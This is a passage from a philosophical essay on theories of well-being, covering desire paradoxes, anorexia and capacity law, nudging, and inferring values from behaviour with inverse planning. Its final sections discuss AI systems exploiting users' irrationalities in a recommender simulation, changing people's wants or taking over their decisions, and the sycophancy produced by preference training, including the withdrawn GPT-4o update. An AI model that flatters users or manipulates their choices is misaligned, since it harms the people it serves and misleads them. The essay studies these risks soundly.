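Heathwood's first response is that everyone faces a puzzle like this. If a man's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied, then that desire is satisfied if and only if it isn't. This puzzle doesn't depend on any theory of well-being, and Heathwood expects that whatever solves it will also solve the one about being badly off. One solution is to deny that anyone can have such a desire.

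Bradley thinks this doesn't put everyone in the same position. It may be impossible to want all one's desires frustrated, but wanting one's life to go badly seems perfectly possible, and it leads to a contradiction only if the desire theory is true.

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, defends a desire theory but agrees that it is a strain to deny that people ever want to be badly off. He imagines a self-loathing man in a bar who knows what well-being is and says he wants his own to be negative, not because he deserves punishment, but just because he wants it. Denying that he wants this leads to strange results. Suppose he is eating peanuts, which he wants with an intensity of 20, and his desire to be badly off has an intensity of 10. That desire is frustrated, so his well-being is 20 minus 10, and there is no contradiction. As he eats, he wants the peanuts less. Once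 that desire drops below 10, still wanting to be badly off would produce a contradiction, so he would have to stop wanting it, although he would insist that only his appetite had changed.

Another response is to count only some desires. Bradley considers several ways of doing this and rejects them all. One is to exclude desires for unworthy things. But his character Jeff, who has done terrible things, wants to fare badly out of a sense of justice, and we may think better of him for it. Another is to say that Jeff really wants justice, and that his suffering is only a means to it. But then his suffering satisfies his desire for justice, which benefits him, and the contradiction returns.

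Excluding desires about one's own desires would also exclude the smoker's wish to be rid of his craving, and he seems better off if that wish comes true. Excluding desires about one's whole life doesn't remove the contradiction. Suppose that a man's only desire on Tuesday is that his life not go well on Wednesday, and his only desire on Wednesday is that it went well on Tuesday. If Tuesday went well, his Tuesday desire was satisfied, so Wednesday did not go well. But then his Wednesday desire was not satisfied, so Tuesday did not go well. If Tuesday did not go well, the same reasoning shows that it did.

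Skow notes that the informed-endorsement view may avoid the problem, because a person who knew all the facts and thought clearly might no longer want to be badly off. Jeff's case makes this less certain, because he might know everything about his crimes and want to suffer even more as a result.

Skow's own solution is to let desires be satisfied by degrees. Someone who wants to run a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01 has surely got some of what she wanted. Similarly, the wish to be badly off can be more or less satisfied, depending on how badly off the person is. In the simplest version, there is a highest possible level of well-being at any moment, *M*, and a lowest, −*M*. If the man's well-being is *W*, his wish is satisfied to degree −*W*/*M*. This runs from 1 when he is as badly off as possible to −1 when he is as well off as possible. His total is then

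*W* = *o* − *wW*/*M*, which gives *W* = *oM*/(*M* + *w*).

With *o* = −2, *w* = 5 and *M* = 20, his well-being is −40/25, or −1.6. His wish is satisfied to degree 0.08, which adds 0.4 to the −2 and gives −1.6. He is slightly badly off, but a little less so than he would be without the wish. Skow shows that the method works as long as the degree of satisfaction changes smoothly with well-being, even without a maximum or a straight line. One side of the equation rises as the other falls, so they must meet somewhere.

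Skow admits that his theory still rules out one desire, a wish to be badly off that is completely satisfied just below zero welfare and not satisfied at all at zero or above. He doubts that people can tell by introspection whether their wishes have so sharp a cutoff. Ruling out this desire seems easier to accept than denying that the man in the bar wants what he says he wants.

Some desire theorists deny that failing to get what one wants is bad in itself. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, tentatively concludes that the bad thing is getting what one is averse to. On this view, a man who isn't badly off loses nothing when his wish to be badly off fails, so his total is *o* instead of *o* − *w*. That removes the contradiction when *o* is zero or more. It remains when *o* is −2, because his total is still 3 if he is badly off and −2 if he isn't. And if the man also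 hates the thought of doing well, that aversion restores the −*w*.

Theories based on judgment do better here. According to *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, nobody can coherently judge that it is good for him, in itself, that his life goes badly for him. A theory that counts only coherent judgments can therefore ignore this one. But the paper gives another case that is a problem for such theories. Pythagoras dislikes the number ten, and judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of his judgments about his own good came true. Exactly nine others have. If this one also comes true, the total is ten, so it hasn't come true. If it doesn't, the total is nine, so it has. His judgment is peculiar, but it would have led to no contradiction if eight others had come true instead of nine, so it is harder to dismiss as incoherent.

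### A husband who knows he is despised

Quoyle, a character in E. Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*, doesn't want to suffer, but he wants his wife, Petal Bear, who steals from him, insults him and openly disappears for weeks with other men. He knows all this and adores her. She dies in a car crash while leaving him, and he can't stop mourning her. An aunt persuades him to move to Newfoundland, where he writes a column for a local newspaper, makes friends and slowly becomes less self-destructive.

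Hawkins doubts that more information would have corrected Quoyle's desire for his wife. Quoyle already knows that he could divorce her and change the locks. The facts would end his hope that she will come to love him, but he might go on wanting her because he thinks so little of himself. Hawkins also thinks an ideal adviser is unlikely to give Quoyle good advice if that adviser is Quoyle with full information and the same low opinion of himself.

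In the novel, his family is unloving and sometimes abusive, so an autonomy condition might discount his attitude to himself. In Hawkins's milder retelling, his parents merely admire people who are good-looking and assertive. Their shy, awkward son adopts their standards to please them and fails to meet them, so in this version his low opinion of himself is his own.

An objectivist can fault Quoyle's desire directly, since the marriage contains no love or friendship for him to benefit from. But explaining why he is badly off doesn't require an objective standard. He most wants his wife to love him, and every evening with her frustrates that desire. On Heathwood's simple theory, her company can therefore be good for him in itself, because he wants it, and still be bad for him all things considered. On Hawkins's revised subjectivism, his life in Newfoundland can also count as better for him,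 because it seems good to him once he is living it, even though he couldn't see this when he was married.

The objectivist has a greater advantage if Quoyle wants less. Suppose he gives up hoping for love and wants only that his wife come home now and then. She does, and he is content. He knows the facts, and his low expectations are his own. His case then raises the same problem for subjectivists as the cheerful wife's.

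### What patients say afterward

People like Quoyle might later be glad to have lost what they wanted, but that wouldn't prove they were wrong to want it. Anorexia provides some evidence about such changes of mind, because patients who refuse food are sometimes treated against their will. *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) cites research suggesting that patients can change their minds about compulsion afterwards, and reports interviews with 29 young women about their views of it. Interviews with so few people can show the reasons patients give, but not how many patients change their minds.

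Even if most did, their approval would be ambiguous. Suppose a woman refuses food, her doctors feed her through a tube, and two years later she thanks them. Perhaps starvation had narrowed her thinking and food restored her ability to judge her situation. Or perhaps the treatment gave her new values, because she spent months with people who wanted her to agree with them and would let her go home sooner if she did. She would be grateful either way, just as the man whose drinking water gave him a passion for television was glad of the change.

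Continued resentment is no easier to interpret. A woman who still objects after two years may still be ill, or she may be right that her doctors wronged her. A survey of former patients also leaves out anyone who has died or avoids doctors, so it may miss many who would have objected.

Her later gratitude would count for more if she had said during her illness that part of her wanted someone to stop her, because it would then fit something she already thought. The same is true if it lasted long after treatment, when she had nobody to please, or if it matched what she valued before she became ill. A comparison with people who recovered without any pressure would be better still, but they may be hard to find. Tan, Stewart and colleagues point to research suggesting that patients often face compulsion and coercion even without a formal order.

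What she approves of also matters. She may be glad to be alive but still want to be thinner than is safe. Or she may no longer want that, but still think her doctors had no right to force-feed her.

### Unwise decisions in English law

Courts have to decide before anyone knows what the patient will say afterward. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and it forbids treating someone as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. But a person lacks capacity if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate her decision. So the law officially judges how she decides rather than whether the result is good for her.

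The requirement to use or weigh information causes the most trouble in anorexia. Hill Dickinson's *Anorexia nervosa and capacity*, a law firm's summary of a 2023 judgment, describes a patient known as Beatrice, who was intelligent and understood without doubt that she would die if she continued to eat only 260 calories a day. The judge still held that anorexia had made her unable to decide about food and fluids. Watkins's *Northamptonshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust V AB* discusses a 2020 case about whether another patient could decide on tube feeding. That judge also found the patient intelligent and articulate.

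In anorexia, it is hard to tell someone who can't weigh the risk of death from someone who weighs it and cares more about being thin. Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006), in *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents, and gave the patients a standard test of competence. They found difficulties in how the patients thought, but also changes in what they valued. They concluded that anorexia may compromise competence in ways that traditional legal tests miss. If the illness has changed a patient's values, she may reason well from them to a decision that kills her. Calling those values a symptom is plausible, but it goes beyond asking whether she can weigh information.

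Many psychiatrists seem to think that anorexia can compromise a patient's competence to refuse treatment even when she can understand the risks. For *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Doll and colleagues (2008) surveyed psychiatrists about a fictional patient like this. Seventy-two percent agreed, at least slightly, that having anorexia almost certainly compromised her competence to refuse, while 23 percent disagreed.

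*Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (Open Justice Court of Protection, 2024) describes a worry raised by someone who observed a hearing about a patient called Pam. If the diagnosis alone is enough to show that a patient lacks capacity, no patient with anorexia can ever refuse treatment. The observer thought that Pam put her case eloquently and that the psychiatrists struggled to show why she lacked capacity. The reply on the site was that anorexia profoundly affects how people think about food and weight, but leaves their thinking about other matters, such as money, relatively intact.

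This contrast is useful because it compares the patient with herself. If a woman weighs risks sensibly when she rents a flat, but can't keep the same kind of risk in mind when someone offers her a meal, the court has evidence of a problem that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion of thinness. But a hunger striker may also reason differently about food than about everything else, and people don't conclude from this that he can't decide for himself. The two cases differ partly because he is refusing food for the sake of something else, and would gladly eat if he could achieve that another way. The court has to find out whether anything similar is true of the patient.

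Even then, the finding about her capacity wouldn't settle what is good for her. If she has capacity, the law lets her refuse food whether or not refusing is a mistake. If she lacks it, the court must decide what is in her best interests, and it may conclude that force-feeding her would do more harm than good.

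## Separating values from mistakes in what people choose

A court can question a patient and her doctors before it decides what is good for her, but an economist advising on a new tax usually knows only what people buy or what they would pay. According to Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference*, the revealed preference approach treats this information as enough to measure their well-being, because it assumes that people choose only what they most prefer and that getting what they prefer makes them better off.

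### When choices are evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that getting what you prefer always makes you better off, because preferences can be unselfish or rest on false beliefs. Cost-benefit analysis, which measures benefits by what people would pay for them, therefore seems to rely on a mistaken theory of well-being. Hausman and McPherson reply that it needs only the claim that preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of how to serve them, which is not a theory of well-being. Preferences can be useful evidence of what is good for someone without determining it, just as the ordinary watch in Enoch's comparison is useful without determining the time.

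Fanciullo reports three conditions that Hausman later set for treating a choice as evidence of what is good for the person. She must be adequately informed about her options, exercise good judgment, and choose on the basis of her own interests. Economists can check these conditions using platitudes, for example that adequate food and good friends usually make a life better. The man at the polluted river isn't adequately informed, and the kidney donor isn't choosing out of self-interest. The cheerful wife who lives for her husband is harder to classify, because we can't tell from the platitudes whether she has lost sight of her own interests or fulfills them by serving his.

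Fanciullo himself is more pessimistic about choices. In an example he takes from Hausman, Jill would prefer wine at dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband she would stay sober. In Heathwood's terms, she wants the water behaviorally but is attracted to the wine, and Fanciullo agrees with him that only attraction bears on well-being. People constantly go to dentists and early meetings that don't attract them, so Fanciullo concludes that choices are too loosely connected to attraction even to be evidence of it.

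This goes too far, because if someone with no promises to keep picks vanilla over chocolate, her choice is good evidence that vanilla attracts her more. Fanciullo's examples show that economists have to know what kind of choice they are looking at, which they can't learn from the choice alone.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments and employers should steer people's choices without taking options away, for example by enrolling workers in a pension plan that they can leave. They wanted to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles*, the economist Robert Sugden argued that Thaler and Sunstein switched between two readings of "as judged by themselves", one that applies widely but is no defense against the charge of paternalism, and another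 that is a better defense but applies to far fewer cases.

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, replied that he and Thaler accept a mild paternalism about means, like that of a GPS device, which takes the destination from the driver and chooses the route. He gave examples of three kinds:

- Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets. His doctor sends him text messages, and he is glad of them.
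- Ted smokes and wishes he could stop. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets upset him so much that he quits, and he is glad he did.
- Thomas is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. If his doctor emphasizes what he could lose by refusing it, he has it. If she emphasizes what he could lose by having it, he refuses. He is content either way.

Sugden agrees that the test works for Luke and Ted, but he doubts that many people see themselves as Ted does. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70 percent said they had a self-control issue. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, answers that the question covered any issue, "large or small", in any area of life, and that it began by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. A British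 betting firm with 2.7 million online users let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That is a small share, but it may understate the problem, since someone with poor self-control may also fail to lock their account.

The two disagree more deeply about Thomas. Sunstein concedes that the test can't settle which of the doctor's two ways of talking is better, and that someone has to inquire directly into Thomas's welfare. He thinks the test still helps by ruling out nudges that people would dislike afterward. Sugden doubts that Thomas's contentment would last. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might look at a website that emphasizes the risks and wish he had refused. His judgment depends on how someone presents the facts, so it can't determine how the doctor should present them.

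Carlsmith's altruist had the same difficulty with the novel, and Thomas's case shows that it can arise without an extraordinary book. Economists often reply that Thomas has a latent preference, which is what he would choose if he were informed and free of error. Sugden calls this idea "psychologically ungrounded". He seems to be right about Thomas, because both presentations may be accurate and Thomas may make no mistake in responding to either. But Luke clearly intends to take his medicine, and we don't need a theory of latent preferences to see that he keeps forgetting it.

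### Working backward from a choice

Ben takes a can of anchovies from a store shelf. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If we already know he hates anchovies, a mistake is the better explanation.

This way of reasoning is called inverse planning. An observer starts with a model of how wants and beliefs lead to choices, then uses probability to work backward from a choice to the wants and beliefs that probably produced it. The psychologist Chris Baker and his colleagues proposed it in 2009 as an account of how people understand one another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes later versions in which the person being observed may act on false beliefs.

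Researchers who want AI systems to learn people's values use a related method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her behavior. The reward function assigns a number to each thing she might do in each situation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) explains that the method usually assumes people choose what is best by their own standards, apart from random errors.

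But people's errors aren't random. Someone who smokes every day and wishes he could quit makes the same choice every time, so an observer who allows only for random error will conclude that he values smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses this example to show that a model can predict a person's behavior well and still be wrong about what he values. The paper's own model includes two kinds of systematic error, false belief and inconsistency over time.

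### Donuts and the vegetarian cafe

In the model, a person chooses an action *a* with probability proportional to e^(*α*·EU(*a*)). EU(*a*) is the action's expected utility given her beliefs, and *α* measures how reliably she picks the best action. If *α* is 0, she chooses at random. She also values a reward *d* days away at 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures her impatience.

This formula predicts that people will change their minds. If *k* is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person offered $100 now takes it instead. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100.

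Evans and colleagues apply the model to people walking through a small grid of streets to find a meal. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, which passes a donut store, and when she gets close to the store she goes in. She is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

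The model is given only the routes. It considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and gives more weight to those that make the observed route likely. From Alice's route, it infers that she is either naive or acting very erratically. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

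In another example, the observer sees someone go to the donut store twice and the cafe once. The model gives a 59 percent probability that she prefers the cafe. A model that doesn't allow for inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as random error.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgments. They showed 120 people one of the two routes, with evidence that the walker usually preferred the cafe, and most of them favored explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without being told what the walker knew or liked. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the same three explanations highest. Finally, 50 people saw the two trips for donuts and the one to the cafe, and 54 percent thought the walker preferred the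 cafe.

The last result could easily be chance, because 54 percent of 50 is only 27 people. The results also show at most that the model interprets behavior as people do. If people tend to see a weakness for donuts where someone simply likes them, the model will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues themselves say that researchers need a standard other than human judgment.

The model also assumes that what a person prefers is what she would choose if she didn't discount the future. That is reasonable for donuts, but the researchers built this assumption into the model rather than learning it from anyone's route.

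### One refusal and three explanations

Suppose a woman refuses a free test for a disease that, unlike Huntington's, doctors can treat if they find it early. Her chance of having it is 20 percent, and early treatment would then be worth 50 to her, so the expected gain from testing is 10. The effort of taking the test offsets 1 of that, which seems to leave her 9 better off if she takes it.

Let *p* be the risk she believes she has, *δ* the fraction of its full value at which she counts a future benefit, and *D* her dread of learning the result. She refuses if

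50*pδ* < 1 + *D*.

Any one of three things could explain her refusal:

- She dreads knowing, and the dread is worth more than 9. If it is worth 12, taking the test would leave her 3 worse off. The clinic could try to make the news easier to bear, or leave her alone.
- She thinks her risk is under 2 percent. The clinic should tell her the true figure.
- She counts future benefits at less than a tenth of their value. The clinic could offer the test when she is already there for something else, or give her a small reward on the day.

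Smaller amounts of each can also combine to make her refuse. With a dread of 3, a believed risk of 10 percent and a *δ* of 0.7, the test's benefit is worth 50 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 3.5 to her, less than the 4 she loses by taking it. None of the three would be enough alone.

The right explanation matters because help that suits one woman can harm another. If a frightened woman's dread really is worth 12 and the clinic keeps sending reminders until she gives in, it has made her worse off on any theory that counts the dread as bad for her. Telling a woman her true risk won't help her much if she already knows it and can't make herself care about next decade.

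Her refusal alone doesn't help an observer choose between the explanations. Suppose the observer initially assigns probabilities of 50 percent to a false belief, 30 percent to impatience and 20 percent to dread, and each would certainly make her refuse. When she refuses, these probabilities don't change. If she then hears her true risk, believes it and still refuses, the observer can rule out the false belief. The probability of impatience rises to 60 percent and that of dread to 40 percent.

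Further choices could help to separate these two, but some choices fit both. Suppose she discounts the future as Evans and colleagues' formula implies, with a *k* of 1 per year, and the benefit of treatment comes ten years after the test. Today the expected gain of 10 is worth 0.91 to her, which is less than the effort, so she refuses. If the clinic offers a test in a year's time, the effort counts as 0.5 to her now and the gain as 0.83, so she makes an appointment. When the day comes, she cancels it. Impatience would explain these choices, but so would dread that grows as the day approaches.

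Even if the observer could establish that dread explains the refusal, she wouldn't know whether refusing was a mistake. The 12 might measure how bad knowing would be for the woman, or how bad she wrongly expects it to be.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this kind of ambiguity remains even when an observer knows a person's policy, which is what she would do in every possible situation. The paper describes her as having a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior and includes all her biases. The observer tries to infer both from her policy.

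Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows a person's whole policy, and so can predict everything she will ever do. Even then, any reward function fits her behavior, because whatever values we attribute to her, there is a possible planner that would produce her actual behavior regardless of those values. An AI system that relied on a guess about her values could do great harm. Whatever it did for her, her behavior would be consistent with some values by which its mistake was at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

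Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. By this measure, three absurd explanations of the woman's behavior do very well:

- She values nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- At every moment, she values doing exactly what she then does, and she does it perfectly.
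- At every moment, she most dislikes doing exactly what she then does, and she always picks what she dislikes most.

Every explanation that fits her behavior can be used to generate that behavior, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of it. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to such a description, so they are close to the minimum length.

A sensible explanation needs more detail. People will pay more or less for something after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's values and errors would have to include the size of each such effect for that person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would therefore be longer than the absurd explanations, though they offer this as a conjecture, not a proof.

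Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse both parts of any sensible account, so that the person values the opposite of everything and pursues it in exactly the opposite way, the two reversals cancel out. The behavior is the same, and the program is hardly longer. For example, an account in which the woman wants to be healthy and dreads bad news is about as simple as one in which she wants to be ill, longs for bad news, and pursues both in exactly the wrong way.

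Someone could escape these results by designing a programming language in which the sensible account is a single symbol, but they would already have to know which account was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that such a language is possible and limit their claims to reasonable languages, though they can't define "reasonable" exactly.

Looking inside a person's head might help us tell their values from their mistakes. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger. She calls instead of folding. She may want his money and think she will probably win, given the cards. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing, and think she will probably lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calculated her chances from the cards or from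 Bob's behavior. But we would have to know what each part of the program stood for, and nobody can yet read a brain that way.

### Assumptions that make inference possible

People do infer each other's values and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" that we did not learn from observation alone. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. Other assumptions concern conflicts within a person, such as the assumption that her moral values matter more than her tastes.

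If we assume that people seldom want to be ill, we can rule out the reversed account of the woman who refuses the test. If we also assume that a choice is a mistake when it depends on a false belief about its effects, we can say that she was wrong to refuse because she underestimated her risk. This is compatible with every theory of well-being considered so far, but the theories differ on how to treat her impatience and her dread. Heathwood's simple theory doesn't discount later desires, so it counts neglect of the future as a mistake. It also counts her dread as a real harm, whether or not the dread is well founded. Badhwar might see the dread as part of what is wrong, since it keeps her from seeking the truth. We can't settle this dispute by watching what the woman does, because her behavior is consistent with either view.

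The impossibility result limits practical methods less than its title may suggest, since few researchers try to infer values just by finding the simplest explanation of behavior. Evans and colleagues, for example, assume a good deal about what mistakes people make. The result shows only that no amount of data or computing power could replace such assumptions.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers people who judge outcomes that they can see only partly. If we have a suitable model of what they believe, we can sometimes recover their reward function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect their choices. Suppose we know that Ben always mistakes cans of anchovies for tuna and cans of tuna for anchovies. If he picks the anchovies, we can infer that he prefers tuna. But if he can't tell the cans apart, we can't learn from his choices which fish he prefers.

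*More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational behavior as the result of imperfect memory, and infers how a person's memory fails from what she does. Its method assumes that both the person and the observer know how the world works, and its authors doubt that their memory model is adequate for people as sophisticated as real ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who chooses badly at first but improves with experience. They prove that some methods can learn such a person's preferences, and that in other cases no method can guarantee this. If someone has never tasted pineapple, for example, his first few choices of fruit deserve less weight than his later ones.

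### The misinformed smoker

Behavior is also limited evidence of what people value, because most of what they care about never comes up in their choices. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He argues that an observer can still infer this from his other values, because people value many things as means to others. For example, Miriam gets vaccinated to avoid flu, so someone who knows that she wants to avoid it, and what she believes about vaccines, can predict that she will value the vaccination. An ordinary utility function can represent how much Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the vaccination because she wants to be free of flu.

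In his formula, the value of an outcome to a person is its intrinsic value plus the difference they believe it makes to other things they value. This makes it easy to calculate what someone would want if they were better informed. Suppose smoking has an intrinsic value of 4 for a man, illness has a value of −100, and he believes that smoking raises his risk of illness by 1 percentage point when it really raises it by 20. Smoking is worth 4 − 1 = 3 to him now, but it would be worth 4 − 20 = −16 if he knew the true risk.

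De Font-Reaulx ends by asking whether an AI system should help a smoker of this kind to smoke, when he does so only because he thinks the effect on his health is negligible. The paper leaves the question open. The simple desire theory and the informed-endorsement view both imply that smoking is bad for this man overall, because he wants to stay well. But they don't settle whether the system may refuse his request, which is a question about who may decide. The system could begin by telling him how smoking affects his health.

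Like Hubin's theory, the calculation changes only the man's beliefs about effects, not his intrinsic values. It would produce good advice for the man at the river, but it would take as given the guilty man's wish to suffer and the cheerful wife's devotion to her husband.

### What else a system could do with this knowledge

To learn people's values from their behavior, a system also has to learn how they are irrational, and it could use this knowledge against them. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this danger with a simulation of a service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Each video has five features that appeal to people's preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The better a video matches a user on all ten, the more likely she is to watch it to the end. But she benefits only if it matches her preferences closely enough to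 be better than what she would otherwise have done.

Averaged over 150 users, a service that had complete information about them and was designed only to get them to finish the video succeeded about 77 percent of the time and left them about 2.4 units a day worse off. When a service chose the video each user would most prefer, users finished it only about 46 percent of the time but were about 3 units a day better off. Under the service designed only for completion, users did worst at first if it started with information about their weaknesses, and best if it started with information about their preferences. These differences shrank as the service learned the rest from what users watched.

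Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of their values. Their simulation gives this only limited support, because they stipulated that users gain nothing from features that exploit their weaknesses, and because the gap between −2.4 and 3 comes from the service's objective rather than the information it had. But the stipulation is realistic in some cases. They cite an experiment in which some people clicked on more links because they couldn't find what they wanted. A company that treated those clicks as revealed preferences would have made its website worse.

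Even a system that aims to satisfy people's preferences might try to change them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann model an AI system that can replace a person's way of choosing with another. If the system assigns even a small probability to her new wants being her real ones, it may do best by giving her wants that are very easy to satisfy. And if she often fails to get what she values, a system that maximizes her reward function gains by taking over her decisions. They note that their mathematics does not yet represent self-determination, so nothing in it counts against this.

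Gorman and Armstrong recommend that AI systems learn people's values directly, instead of learning their biases first and then deducing their values from what they do. Asking people is the obvious way to do this, but Gorman and Armstrong also warn that people often don't say what they really want.

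## What people's statements and approval reveal about their values

Suppose a woman tells a careers adviser that she wants to be a teacher. She may be trying to report a desire she already has, and she could be wrong, because she may only like the thought of telling people that she teaches. Or saying it may help to make it true. If she has wavered for months and finally says that she wants to spend her life teaching, she may be making up her mind by saying so.

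If a woman sincerely says that teaching is good for her, her statement is very good evidence that she believes it. It is weaker evidence that the work attracts her, and only a first estimate of what she would want if she were informed. How much the statement tells us about what is good for her therefore depends on which of these forms of endorsement makes a thing good for her.

### Discovering a value or changing it

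Suppose someone teaches for a term, leaves, and says, "I thought I wanted this, but I didn't." She seems to be correcting a belief about her own values. People often reason about themselves this way. They treat boredom, pleasure and disgust as evidence of what they value, and discount these feelings when something else would explain them.

For example, she might initially think there is a 50 percent chance that teaching suits her. Suppose she has a 20 percent chance of being miserable in her first week if it does, and an 80 percent chance if it doesn't. If she is miserable, she should lower her estimate to 20 percent. But suppose she had flu that week, which made her chance of being miserable 90 percent if teaching suits her and 95 percent if it doesn't. Then she should lower her estimate only to 49 percent.

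One could object that she learned about teaching, not about her values. She always wanted work she would enjoy, and now she knows that teaching isn't it. Or her values may have changed. A man of 40 who has stopped caring about fame can still think that he really did value it at 16.

These interpretations matter to anyone who uses her statements as data. If she has discovered what she valued all along, her original statement was false. If she has learned what teaching is like, the statement was true but rested on ignorance. If her values have changed, her statement was true when she made it but is now out of date. We can't tell from her words alone which of these happened.

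Even discounting the week of flu assumes that her reactions while ill don't reveal her values. Someone could say instead that she values teaching only when she is well, and nothing in her reactions would prove this wrong. Few people would insist on this in the case of flu, but some disputes about values have the same form. One person thinks the pleasures of the experience machine would trick him into approving of it, while another thinks they would show him what he really cared about. So although people reason as if they were discovering values they already had, it doesn't follow that such values always exist.

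### How approval becomes a score

Companies that build chatbots depend heavily on a simple kind of statement, a person's judgment that one answer is better than another. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), developers then commonly train a second model, a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions to train the first. Many developers now also use examples generated from written principles, but human feedback is still central.

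The next stage is reinforcement learning. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, has it write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has the score *r*(A) and answer B has the score *r*(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

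P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

The chance that a person prefers A depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If a proportion *p* of people prefer A, the difference is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan for a restaurant that will lose money. One answer explains why the plan will fail, and the other tells him it is brilliant. If people prefer the flattering answer 70 percent of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The formula doesn't include accuracy, so the difference would be the same if the plan really were brilliant and 70 percent of people preferred the praise.

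The score also leaves out people's reasons. Some may have missed the flaw in the plan, which is an error. Others may have noticed it and decided that encouragement matters more. Still others may have enjoyed the praise, although they would say they want an honest adviser. This last group isn't necessarily mistaken about anything, but what they enjoy conflicts with what they say they want.

Training can then exaggerate the preference. A common form of reinforcement learning, carried out perfectly, multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(*d*/*β*), where *d* is the difference in their scores and *β* sets how closely the model is kept to its earlier behavior. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before this training and *β* is 0.2, the odds in favor of flattery become e^(0.85/0.2), or about 70 to 1. The restaurant owner would hear that his plan is brilliant about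 99 percent of the time, even though 30 percent of the comparisons favored the honest answer.

The Bradley–Terry model reproduces whatever people approve of, including answers they would stop approving of if they knew more. It has no built-in bias toward flattery. If people check the facts and prefer accurate answers, accurate answers get the higher scores.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Researchers call an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests, "sycophancy". On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

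OpenAI said that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

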